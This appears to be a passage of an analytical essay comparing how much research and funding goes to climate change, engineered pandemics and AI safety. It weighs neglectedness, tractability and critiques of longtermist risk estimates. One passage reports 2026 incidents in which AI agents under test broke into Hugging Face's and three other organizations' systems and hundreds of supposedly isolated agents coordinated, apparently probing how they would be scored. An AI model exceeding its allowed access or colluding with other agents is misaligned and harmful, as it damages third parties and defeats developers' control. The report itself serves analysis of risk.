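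In 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter, and in 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. These events made the danger from asteroids easier to imagine, so the asteroid case is consistent with the idea that availability matters. It also shows that a country can fund protection before anything like the worst case has happened.

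Asteroid research is also easier to fund than research on AI or engineered pathogens. Astronomers can calculate an orbit decades ahead, and they agree about what an impact would do. No industry loses money if NASA finds more asteroids. The work can also be finished. NASA planned for its planetary defense spending to fall from $346 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, as construction of the telescope winds down. Legislators can approve such a program more easily than an open-ended one on a danger where experts disagree about what to measure.

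### Laws, industries and defenders in Congress

American climate research, like the asteroid survey, is backed by law. A law that requires a report every few years gives agencies a reason to keep funding the science even when public interest falls.

The American climate law doesn't set a spending level, however, and reported spending was flat between 2010 and 2020. Countries without such a law have also produced large bodies of climate research, so a mandate probably does more to sustain a research program than to expand it.

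Climate research also has support because many people's work depends on its results. Farmers, insurers, power companies and builders need information about the future climate, and companies that sell batteries or low-carbon cement pay engineers to improve their products. This is consistent with the large share of climate papers that are about technology. Drug companies have less reason to prepare for an engineered pandemic, because governments are the only likely buyers of a vaccine against a disease that doesn't exist yet.

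The amount of research seems to depend less on an industry's size than on whether the industry can use the results. The AI industry is enormous, but for years it produced very little safety research, because companies earned money from more capable systems, not safer ones. Companies have funded more work on human feedback, which has commercial value as well as safety value.

An established field also has people who will defend it. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NASA's Earth science about twice what the White House had asked for. Kiraly credits a campaign that sent nearly 85,000 messages to Congress. He works for the Planetary Society, which helped run the campaign, so he may overstate its effect, but support was broad, with final votes of 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate.

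Where research is done can matter as much to its funding as its subject. The Planetary Society's *NASA is funded. Now what?* reports that the White House budget office announced in December 2025 that it would dismantle the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado. Lawmakers from the state responded by holding up a package of spending bills in the Senate. Biodefense agencies and laboratories also have home-state defenders in Congress, which largely protected their budgets. Most AI safety organizations are young nonprofits with private donors, so few legislators would see them as local employers.

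### Secrecy

Biologists and AI companies keep some of their work private, so counting papers underestimates the amount of research in their fields. If that explained climate change's lead, the gap should be smaller when research is measured by spending instead.

In biology it does shrink, but mainly because the budgets include work on natural diseases. Secrecy also can't be large enough to explain the gap in papers. If there were really as many studies of deliberate biological threats as there are climate papers, 99.7 percent of them would have to be secret:

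$$1 - \frac{42}{14{,}000} = 0.997$$

For AI safety, the figure would be about 91 percent, based on the count from ten conferences. That isn't plausible either, given how few people worked in the field until recently. Secrecy probably has more effect on which topics are missing, since people have the most reason to keep the worst biological scenarios and the details of a company's defenses private.

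### Disagreement about the danger

Most climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, while AI researchers still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Funders may not want to pay for research on a danger that respected scientists consider imaginary, and young researchers may worry about looking foolish for studying it. Jehn and colleagues found this disagreement even within the literature on catastrophe. Several papers in their AI cluster reject the arguments for existential risk from AI and recommend focusing on dangers such as biotechnology or nuclear weapons instead.

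This explanation probably fits the years before 2020 best. It implies that engineered pandemics should get more research than AI safety, because hardly anyone doubts that people can make pathogens more dangerous. But the paper counts are higher for AI safety.

Doubt can also be a reason to do research. Climate papers grew by 15.7 percent a year between 1990 and 1995, long before the IPCC called warming unequivocal. Governments wanted the research partly because they didn't know the answer. Climate scientists still disagree about the worst outcomes, and only two documents in the climate cluster of the same review discuss what an existential risk from climate change would be. Agreement that the planet is warming was enough to support a large field, most of which is not about extinction.

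Experts can also be wrong to doubt a risk. Yudkowsky recounts that when Leo Szilard suggested that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb possible, Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought the chance was too remote to investigate.

### Careers and journals

Researchers need somewhere to publish, colleagues who can review their work and departments that will hire them. Climate scientists have all of these, but Jehn and colleagues found that people who study catastrophe in general have few. No journal covers the whole field. *Futures* publishes mostly the founding theoretical work, and *AI & Society* mostly work on AI. Many of the most prolific authors belong to four organizations, one of which, the Future of Humanity Institute, has closed. About 60 percent of publications come from authors in the United States and the United Kingdom, and Jehn and colleagues note that people elsewhere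 find it hard to enter the field.

Prevention is also hard to reward. Nassim Taleb, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, points out that it is hard to tell whether a precaution prevented an accident or there wouldn't have been one anyway. A researcher who improves a climate model can show a hiring committee that it fits the data better, but one who makes an engineered pandemic slightly less likely has no similar evidence to present.

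If careers matter this much, a new risk should attract researchers fastest when an existing discipline can study it with its usual methods. AI safety fits this pattern closely. Silva and Oduro found that 97 percent of safety papers appeared at ordinary machine learning and language processing conferences, and that 72 percent covered three topics: interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training. All three use skills that machine learning researchers already have.

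Unlike climate change, engineered pandemics have no academic field of their own. The subject falls between microbiology, public health, security studies and engineering, and a paper that impresses people in one of these fields may count for little in another.

### What the growth of AI safety supports

AI safety went from 160 papers at the ten conferences in 2023 to 1,282 in 2025, so it offers a chance to see which explanations can account for a fast change. Some of the increase is just the growth of the conferences. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked five large ones from 2017 to 2025 and found that they grew fastest in 2023–2025, when the number of accepted papers rose in a single year by more than the whole total for 2017. For the ten conferences, the two effects separate like this:

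$$\frac{1{,}282}{160} \approx \frac{20{,}160}{10{,}736} \times \frac{6.4\%}{1.5\%} \approx 1.9 \times 4.3$$

The conferences nearly doubled, but safety's share of their papers more than quadrupled, so conference growth doesn't explain most of the increase in safety research. General concern about AI doesn't seem to be enough to explain the rest, because research on AI ethics, which also deals with harm from these systems and appears at many of the same conferences, stayed between 5 and 7 percent of papers throughout 2020–2025.

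The field's age can't explain the change, because the field was only two years older. Neither can a catastrophe or expert agreement, since AI had not caused a catastrophe and experts still disagreed about the danger. Money probably helped, but the field's largest philanthropic funder didn't more than triple its technical grants until 2025, a year after the number of papers jumped. Most of the papers also have no visible link to safety organizations or their funders.

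Silva and Oduro attribute some of the growth in research to the safety policies of AI companies, which set out the dangers that should trigger action and so influence which tests people build and which research gets funded. These policies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Only 11 papers in the six years were about tests for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the policies did not drive most of the growth. However, companies may do much of that testing without publishing it, so the policies could have influenced research more than the papers suggest.

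Measurability and careers are the explanations that best fit the growth in research on AI risks. Once chatbots were widely used, thousands of researchers could run experiments on a system that sometimes lied, refused or gave dangerous answers, and publish the results at conferences they already attended. Such fast growth isn't unusual for AI. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* finds that topics in the field generally grow in sudden jumps.

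The growth also supports part of what Wiener and Yudkowsky say. Researchers moved toward AI failures they could observe and published very little on catastrophes that have never happened. If this explanation is right, research on engineered pandemics won't grow in the same way unless scientists find safe ways to study the danger, such as testing how well DNA companies screen orders or how quickly a new vaccine can reach people.

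## Whether the gap is a reason to move resources

People who want to move resources toward AI and engineered pandemics usually argue that these threaten humanity's future more than climate change does, and that an extra researcher or dollar achieves more in a field that has few of either. Few people argue for the move just because climate change has more papers.

### The case for moving them

Bostrom measures the scale of a risk partly by the people who would never be born. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of his approach, cite a low estimate by Jason Matheny of $10^{16}$ future lives, which assumes that people never leave Earth. On that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save this many lives in expectation:

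$$10^{16} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{10}$$

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (*Global Policy*, 2013), Bostrom assumed a future population far larger than the number of people now alive. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a billion lives.

If this is right, a danger matters mostly for the chance that it ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total chance of such a catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6. He estimates the chance at about 1 in 10 for AI that isn't aligned with human goals, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. These are his own judgments, not the output of a model, and they include outcomes short of extinction, such as a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

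80,000 Hours ranks the risks similarly. In *Climate change*, its staff look for ways that warming could kill everyone. In the worst case they find, people burn all the fossil fuel they can recover, the clouds that shade the oceans break up, and the planet warms by about 13 °C. They call this very unlikely and expect that much of the land would still be habitable. They think climate change is hundreds of times less likely to cause extinction directly than risks such as catastrophic pandemics. Climate change could also cause extinction indirectly, for example by making a great-power war more likely. Even including such effects, they think it is more than 10 times less likely to cause extinction than nuclear war or pandemics.

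80,000 Hours then considers how neglected climate change is. The profile puts current spending on it at over $640 billion a year, and *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) puts it at over a trillion. Both figures are mostly climate finance, so we can't use them to decide where the next researcher should go.

Total spending on climate change needs adjusting even as a measure of how much the world is doing about it. According to *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile*, a forum post that criticizes an earlier version of the profile, 80,000 Hours once estimated spending at $100 billion to $1,000 billion a year, then cut that to an effective $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because much of the spending would have happened for other reasons.

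### A worked example

To infer that extra resources would be especially valuable in a field because it has few, we need to know how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that when nobody knows how difficult a problem is, the expected benefits of working on it should often grow with the logarithm of the resources. Suppose a solution might take anywhere from ten years of one person's work to a hundred thousand. Going from 100 years of work to 200 is then about as likely to produce the solution as going from 10,000 to 20,000, although the second step takes 100 times as much work.

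Let $S$ be the value of solving the whole problem, $T$ the share of it that one doubling of resources solves, and $R$ the current resources. Then:

$$\text{benefit} = S \times T \times \log_2 R + \text{constant}$$

The value of a little more $R$ is the slope of this curve:

$$\text{marginal value} = \frac{S \times T}{R \ln 2}$$

So marginal value is proportional to scale times tractability, divided by current resources. When we compare two problems, the $\ln 2$ cancels:

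$$\frac{\text{value of extra AI safety research}}{\text{value of extra climate research}} = \frac{S_{\text{AI}}}{S_{\text{climate}}} \times \frac{T_{\text{AI}}}{T_{\text{climate}}} \times \frac{R_{\text{climate}}}{R_{\text{AI}}}$$

We can use paper counts as a rough stand-in for resources in the last ratio. There are about 19 climate papers for each AI safety paper if we compare the selective climate count with the count from the three main AI conferences, and about 4 if we use the broad counts. The table shows how many times as much good an extra unit of AI safety research would do as an extra unit of climate research, under several assumptions about scale and tractability.

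| Scale of AI risk relative to climate change | Tractability of climate change relative to AI risk | Result at 19 to 1 | Result at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 19 | 4 |
| Equal | 5 times | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| One tenth | Equal | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 times | 5 times | 38 | 8 |
| 100 times (Ord's estimates) | 5 times | 380 | 80 |

The fivefold difference in tractability is invented, but 80,000 Hours does consider climate change more tractable than many other catastrophic risks. Emissions are a clear measure of progress, and people have a lot of experience with what reduces them.

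In the second and third rows, the best place for the extra research depends on which papers we count. With Ord's estimates, AI safety is clearly the better choice whichever papers we count, and it would still be better if both fields had the same number of papers. The research gap therefore matters most to people who think the two risks are about the same size.

Tractability could also easily outweigh the gap. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* assumes that doubling the resources for a typical problem has a 10 percent chance of producing a solution. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. According to the post, few solvable problems seem to be much harder than that, so most should fall within a factor of about 100. That is still much larger than the gap, which is a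 factor of 19 or 4.

The same model limits how many resources should move, because the advantage of AI safety research halves each time the field doubles. If the risks are equal in scale and tractability and climate research stays the same size, a 4 to 1 advantage disappears after two doublings and a 19 to 1 advantage after a little over four. The number of safety papers at the ten conferences more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

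An extra dollar might now do more good if spent on engineered pandemics than on AI safety. In a comment on the forum post *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* (Rockwell, 2023), where "AIS" means AI safety, Linch used an estimate of about $1 billion a year for catastrophic biological risks, adjusted for how useful the spending is. If work on AI is ten times as important and tractable, an extra dollar does equal good in both fields once AI safety receives $10 billion a year. By the same reasoning, if the two are equally important and tractable, that point comes at $1 billion. Philanthropists may commit more than that to AI safety in 2026, about $1.5 billion, but nobody has adjusted this figure for usefulness, and some of the grants cover several years.

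### Work that helps without aiming to

Counts of AI safety research leave out people who help by accident. Gavin Leech, who was a doctoral student at the time, tried to estimate their contribution in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000 and then estimated how much of their work is relevant:

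$$\text{relevant share} = (c \times p \times q) + (s \times q)$$

Here $c$ is the share of AI work that aims at better capabilities, and $s$ is the share that aims at making current systems safe. $p$ is the share of capability work that also makes current systems safer, and $q$ is the share of current safety work that will help with much more advanced systems. Leech assumed that a unit of this adjacent work is worth 80 percent less than one aimed directly at the problem.

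Suppose there are 90,000 academics, with invented values of 90 percent for $c$, 5 percent for $p$, 2 percent for $s$ and 10 percent for $q$. The relevant share is 0.65 percent, or 585 people, and the discount reduces them to the equivalent of 117. That is similar to the roughly 110 researchers whose work appeared in a review of the specialist field for 2019. Leech himself concluded that academics might contribute about as much as the specialists, though he had little confidence in the exact numbers.

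Leech also listed nine useful ideas from academia, including adversarial training (training a system on inputs designed to fool it) and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what people want from what they do). One commenter answered that those nine took two decades, while Leech thought specialists had produced two more significant ones in one recent year. The commenter guessed that specialists do about 70 percent of the work by value. He thinks the core problems need focused attention, so people with other aims won't help much with them.

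Another reply, from Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, is that every problem gets this kind of help. A second commenter adds that it would be odd to call animal welfare well funded just because so many academics study animals. Leech doubts that his estimate should change anyone's priorities, since AI safety remains tiny compared with its importance and with investment in capabilities.

This reply only partly succeeds, because the same amount of outside help makes a bigger difference to a small field. If there were 1,900 climate researchers and 100 AI safety researchers, and adjacent work added the equivalent of 100 researchers to each field, the ratio would fall from 19:1 to 10:1. But climate research may get more outside help than AI safety, for instance from weather forecasting and agricultural science, which would push the ratio back up. The broad counts, whose ratio is about 4:1, already include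 a lot of adjacent work in both fields.

Work in related fields probably helps more against engineered pandemics than against the other two risks, but more attention to ordinary disease doesn't always lead to more prevention. In the discussion that Rockwell started, Carl Shulman pointed out that Congress had rejected the Biden administration's pandemic prevention proposals even after COVID-19, and that engineered pandemics were still getting little attention.

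### When returns don't diminish

*Against neglectedness* questions the assumption behind this calculation, that extra work does more good when fewer people are already working on a problem. Work on some problems has almost no benefit until it is finished. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, and an AI system that shares most of its developers' goals might be as dangerous as one that shares none of them. If such a problem needs a fixed amount of work, every hour is equally necessary, so it doesn't matter how many people are already working on it.

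The logarithmic model can handle part of this objection, because Cotton-Barratt first proposed it for a single problem of unknown difficulty. When nobody knows how much work a solution will take, each extra hour of work slightly raises the chance of finding it in time. This holds only if people are very unsure how difficult the problem is. If they knew that alignment would take exactly 100,000 years of work, a shortage of researchers would just mean that the solution was far away.

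Returns can also rise in a young field. Someone has to work out which questions are worth asking and build the tools to study them, and later researchers achieve more as a result. On the other hand, a field may get money before it has enough good projects or people to spend it on. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff suggested treating money and people as ingredients that work best together:

$$\text{effective resources} = \sqrt{\text{funding} \times \text{talent}}$$

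If funding quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same, effective resources double. An extra dollar then adds half as much as before, but an extra researcher adds twice as much. This may be happening in AI safety, where philanthropic funding is on course to roughly triple in a year and the largest funder says that staff time is the main limit on its work. A small donation to AI safety could therefore achieve less than it used to, while a talented student who joins the field could achieve more.

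The essay also argues that a person's fit with a problem can matter much more than how crowded the field is, since a few unusual people often make most of the progress. 80,000 Hours agrees that fit matters and allows for it to make a difference of up to 100 times between problems. The staff member also accepted that such objections probably narrow the difference between AI safety and climate change, but didn't think they reversed the order.

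Timing is some reason to fund young fields early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, other things being equal, people should work earlier and focus on risks that might come early, because more people will join later. This was a stronger argument for funding AI safety in 2015 than it is now, since many of those people have joined the field. Leech expected this growth in 2020, but warned that it might stop if people declared victory too soon.

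### Neglected parts of a large field

Linsefors and Ace (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, point out that a big field can contain important work that hardly anyone is doing. Research on extreme warming may be an example. Another, from 80,000 Hours' climate profile, is research on the release of methane from frozen deposits under the ocean floor. The IPCC expects any release to take centuries or millennia, but 80,000 Hours considers the research underdeveloped and says this adds to its uncertainty about how hot the planet could get.

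Someone could therefore accept the whole argument about marginal value and still put the next dollar into climate research, if it went to the right part of the field. The ratio of 19 to 1 is an average over research on topics from wheat yields to membranes for separating gases, so it is weak evidence about the value of the best remaining project.

One answer to this is that, with so many climate scientists looking for topics, somebody else would probably have done the neglected study anyway. That would be more convincing if researchers reliably chose the most important topics. *Against neglectedness* mentions a list of 76 British animal charities, of which only four appeared to focus on factory farming, although many people in effective altruism consider it the most important issue in animal welfare. Climate researchers seem to have left a similar gap. The literature has grown for decades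 but still includes few studies of how extreme warming could cause societies to collapse.

### Harm that is already happening

There is a strong case for the resources climate change receives, even leaving aside the risk of extinction. Climate change is already doing damage, and it hurts poor people most. In the sources that 80,000 Hours cites, the IPCC expects warming to put hundreds of millions more people at risk of hunger by 2050. A one-meter rise in sea level could displace about half a billion people if nobody adapted, but with flood defenses and other adaptation, the IPCC expects even a two-meter rise to displace only hundreds of thousands. Engineers need climate research to know where to build those defenses and how high.

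The comparison of scale looks very different to someone who counts only deaths this century. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated that warming would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if emissions stayed high. A 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone amounts to a similar number:

$$0.01 \times 8 \text{ billion} = 80 \text{ million}$$

A 10 percent chance of extinction would mean 800 million expected deaths. Ord's 1 in 10 isn't quite comparable, because it includes outcomes other than extinction. A person who gives no extra weight to future generations, and puts the chance of extinction from AI at about 1 percent, would use one of the "equal" rows in the table. In those rows, the answer can depend on whether the research ratio is 19 or 4. Counting only deaths also leaves out much of the harm from warming, such as lost homes, poverty and damage to other species.

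Whether to give future generations so much weight is a philosophical question, and even sympathetic philosophers have doubts. Christian Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future may depend either on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious, or on a tolerance for "Pascalian fanaticism", which means letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit override everything else. Probabilities as small as Bostrom's billionth of a billionth raise this concern. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 isn't tiny, so anyone who accepts it can make the case for AI safety without tolerating fanaticism.

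But the certainty of harm doesn't by itself show that more research would help. Governments already know enough to cut emissions much faster than they do. The case for research money is strongest where people lack knowledge they would use, such as how to adapt to climate change.

### How much weight the AI estimates can bear

Cremer and Kemp think estimates like Ord's are too weak to guide how resources are divided. They say his figure for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, and they doubt such a survey can show whether AI is an existential risk. They also think the usual method is biased toward speculative dangers. Scholars who ask whether a hazard could kill everyone can rule out many climate scenarios because they have a lot of data about the climate. They have much less data about future AI, so it's harder to rule anything out, and AI ends up looking worse. If research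 money is going to follow a ranking of risks, Cremer and Kemp want the ranking to come from a procedure that uses more evidence and that other people can repeat.

Their criticism of the numbers seems right. Nobody can test a forecast that AI has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and experts still disagree by large factors. But the argument for more AI safety research holds even if the estimate is much too high. Dividing Ord's figure for AI by 100 gives 1 in 1,000, the same as his figure for climate change. If tractability is also equal, an extra unit of research still does 19 or 4 times as much good in AI safety as in climate research. His climate figure is also a guess, and Cremer and Kemp would say that it ignores how warming could combine with other crises.

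The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, gives some support to both sides. It says that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. It also judged, early in the year, that existing systems weren't capable enough to cause such a loss but were improving in relevant ways. These findings are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't include a probability that could be used to set budgets.

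Events later in 2026 made part of the danger much less speculative. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organizations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

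These unauthorized intrusions show that capable agents can act outside their developers' intended limits, and in large numbers. They don't show that agents want power or could resist a determined effort to stop them. METR thought the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. The incidents are therefore good evidence for funding research on controlling and monitoring agents, but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

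Weak estimates are also an odd reason to withhold research money, because research is how people improve them. *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and his coauthors, similarly calls for more study of extreme climate outcomes because so little is known about them, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

### Harms that AI does now

Some critics object to AI safety research for a different reason. According to Silva and Oduro, Gebru and Torres (2024) trace much of the safety movement's thinking to early twentieth-century eugenics, through related ideologies that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies' promises of utopia and threats of apocalypse both encourage people to build very powerful AI.

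Silva and Oduro worry that people who reason this way will neglect other harms. They quote Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, who said when asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Most of the safety policies AI companies publish have no threshold for racial discrimination, though Silva and Oduro found exceptions at NVIDIA and Cohere.

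The history can't settle how dangerous AI is, because the origins of an idea don't show whether it is true. But it could help explain why a field overlooks certain harms. Silva and Oduro give a good example: studies have found that tools for filtering toxic language harm speakers of African American English. These tools are safety measures, yet the studies appeared as ethics research.

It's less clear that safety research has taken resources from work on present harms. Ethics papers at the ten conferences nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and their share of all papers rose slightly. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, their share fell to 4.2 percent while the share of safety papers grew to 6.4 percent. Ethics may have lost relative attention there, but this doesn't show that anyone stopped studying discrimination to study catastrophe. Silva and Oduro are also concerned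 with influence over policy, which paper counts don't measure.

If these critics are right, money taken from climate research might be better spent on studying AI systems already used to decide who gets medical care or a job than on AI safety in the narrow sense.

### Do the fields compete at all?

The argument for moving resources assumes that someone can move them. No study seems to have tested whether climate research, biosecurity and AI safety draw on the same money, and the limited evidence suggests they mostly don't. Public agencies pay for much climate research, while AI safety depends heavily on philanthropists and companies. When the White House tried to cut climate research, it also proposed cuts to medical research, and nothing suggests the savings would have gone to AI safety.

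The fields are more likely to compete for resources within a single organization. Coefficient Giving funds both AI safety and biosecurity, so money or staff time it gives to one isn't available for the other. Researchers can also change topics quickly. In 2020, researchers who studied other catastrophes apparently turned to COVID-19. But few glaciologists could start doing interpretability research within a month, and few AI companies would fund glaciology instead.

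80,000 Hours says society should do far more about climate change, and it offers its ranking as advice to readers choosing a career. It doesn't ask governments to spend less on climate. A student who could train in either climate science or machine learning has to choose between them, and a donor who hasn't yet committed to a cause faces a similar choice. The worked example applies much better to them than to a legislature, which could fund more of both.
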